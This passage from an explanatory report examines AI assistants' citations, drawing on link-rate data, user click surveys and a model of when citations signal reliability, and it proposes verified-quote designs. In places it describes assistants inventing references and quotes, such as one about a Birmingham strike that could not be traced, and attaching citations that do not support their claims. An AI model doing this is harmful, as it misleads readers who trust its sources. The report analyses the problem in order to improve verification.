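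A program flagged language that appealed to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a written-out web address. The presence of such language was almost uncorrelated with the presence of an address. A person reviewed a small sample of the flagged answers and found that about two thirds did appeal to an authority. That would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, although the program may also have missed some cases.

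Users may have seen a link in more than one in 75 answers. The ChatGPT and Gemini records lack the fields in which other products store their sources, so a link that appeared on the screen may be missing from the data. Even Perplexity, which is built around cited search, had a written-out address in only 0.5% of its answers.

Perplexity's records keep a separate list of sources, which allows a better test. In 10.3% of its answers, the wording resembled a citation, and about 40% of those answers had no source anywhere in the record. They mentioned evidence without showing it, but they made up only about 4% of all Perplexity's answers.

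The records also can't show whether a source supported the claim, whether anyone clicked it, or whether the user looked elsewhere. In 28.7% of the exchanges, the user asked for evidence or disputed the answer. Biswas and Lin count the rest as acceptance, including any where the user checked the claim on another website and came back satisfied. The conversations may also not be typical, because people chose to share them.

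### How often people open the links

Surveys cover some of what the records leave out, although they rely on self-reports. The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, commissioned one for 2026. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Press Gazette's *Google may buy publishers time* adds that the figure was 41% for a Google search without an AI summary.

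These are intentions rather than recorded clicks, and they concern only links to news and other media. The association also has an interest in the results, because its members lose visitors when people don't click.

GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 as finding that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites the same report but puts regular clicking at 4%. Both can be right, because 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4% of everyone. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of people said they consistently clicked the links in AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

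People probably click links less often than these answers suggest. In the experiment on hedges, participants said they had read the sources much more often than they clicked the links.

Reeves also reports that about a third of users see no need to click when they completely trust the cited source. Reeves (2026) adds in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that a trusted publisher's name makes people trust the answer more. Their trust is reasonable only if the publisher's article supports the claim. Sourcing problems were common in the broadcasters' study, so a respected publisher's name can make people believe something its journalists never wrote.

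### When a citation is a reliability signal

People usually find it harder to cite a source for a claim they made up than for a true one. A model writing from memory doesn't have this difficulty, because it can invent a reference as easily as it can give a real one. A system that attaches the top search results to everything it writes doesn't have it either. If correct and invented claims are equally likely to get a citation, readers who don't open the source learn nothing from the citation about whether the claim is correct.

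A citation becomes informative if the system checks that the source supports the claim before showing the citation. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 80 correct and 20 invented. It shows a citation only if a program finds support in the source, which happens for 80% of the correct claims and 10% of the invented ones. Of the 66 claims with citations, 64 (97%) are correct. Of the 34 claims without citations, 16 (47%) are correct. A reader who needs 90% certainty could use the cited claims without opening the links.

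Readers can also make citations more reliable by checking them, if companies lose something when a citation turns out to be false. Suppose a company gains $g$ points each time a reader accepts an unsupported claim because of its citation, and loses $L$ points each time a reader checks and finds no support. If a share $r$ of readers check, showing the citation pays on average when

$$(1-r)g > rL, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

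If $g$ is 1 and $L$ is 9, a company has reason to remove unsupported citations once more than 10% of readers check. If $L$ is only 1, more than half would have to check. The loss may well be small, since people in Ding and colleagues' experiment did not trust later answers less after seeing a random citation. A company decides how strictly to test citations before showing them, rather than making this choice for each claim.

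Checking a link helps the person who does it even if nobody else checks, but it helps other readers only if the company responds or someone publishes the results. Audits can therefore do some of the checking for everyone. A reader who knows that about 79% of a system's citations support the claims they are attached to can decide whether that is good enough for the purpose, although the figure will be less reliable for kinds of questions the audit didn't cover.

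### Making citations easier to check

Fan and colleagues' postgraduates needed five minutes per claim, so checking an answer with 20 claims would take more than an hour and a half. Much of that work is finding the relevant passage in a long page or PDF. If the assistant displayed the passage beside the claim, the reader would only have to compare the two. If comparing them took 30 seconds per claim, checking the same answer would take ten minutes. In the earlier worked example, halving the effort of each check was enough to make checking the best option.

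The passage has to come from the source, because one from the model's memory may be invented, like the quote about the Birmingham strike that the BBC could not trace. A program can prevent this by copying the words from the retrieved page, or by searching the page for the exact words before displaying them. In 2022, DeepMind researchers built GopherCite, an early system of this kind that gave word-for-word quotes from web pages with its answers.

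An exact quote can still mislead, because the system may quote a sentence that seems to support the claim and omit the next one, which limits or contradicts it. A link that opens the page at the quoted passage would let readers see the surrounding text. Some claims have no single supporting passage, because they combine several sources or summarise a whole paper. A quote from an unreliable page is also no better as evidence than the page itself.

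Designers can also make clear which words a citation covers. A number at the end of a paragraph may apply to the last sentence or to the whole paragraph. When Vykopal and colleagues collected their data, ChatGPT with GPT-4o highlighted the text that each source was meant to support. For the other assistants, the researchers had to infer this from the page layout, as a reader would have to.

Shorter lists of sources might help too. YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two thirds of them uncited. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate the smallest set of sources that covers every supported claim in an answer, and a system could show only those. Readers would not have to open pages that add nothing, but they would lose second sources that independently confirm a claim.

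Features that make answers easier to check could mislead readers who take them as proof. The colours in Highlighted Chain of Thought led students to accept more wrong answers, and a quoted passage might do the same to people who see it but don't read it. Designers therefore need to test quoted passages with wrong answers as well as right ones.
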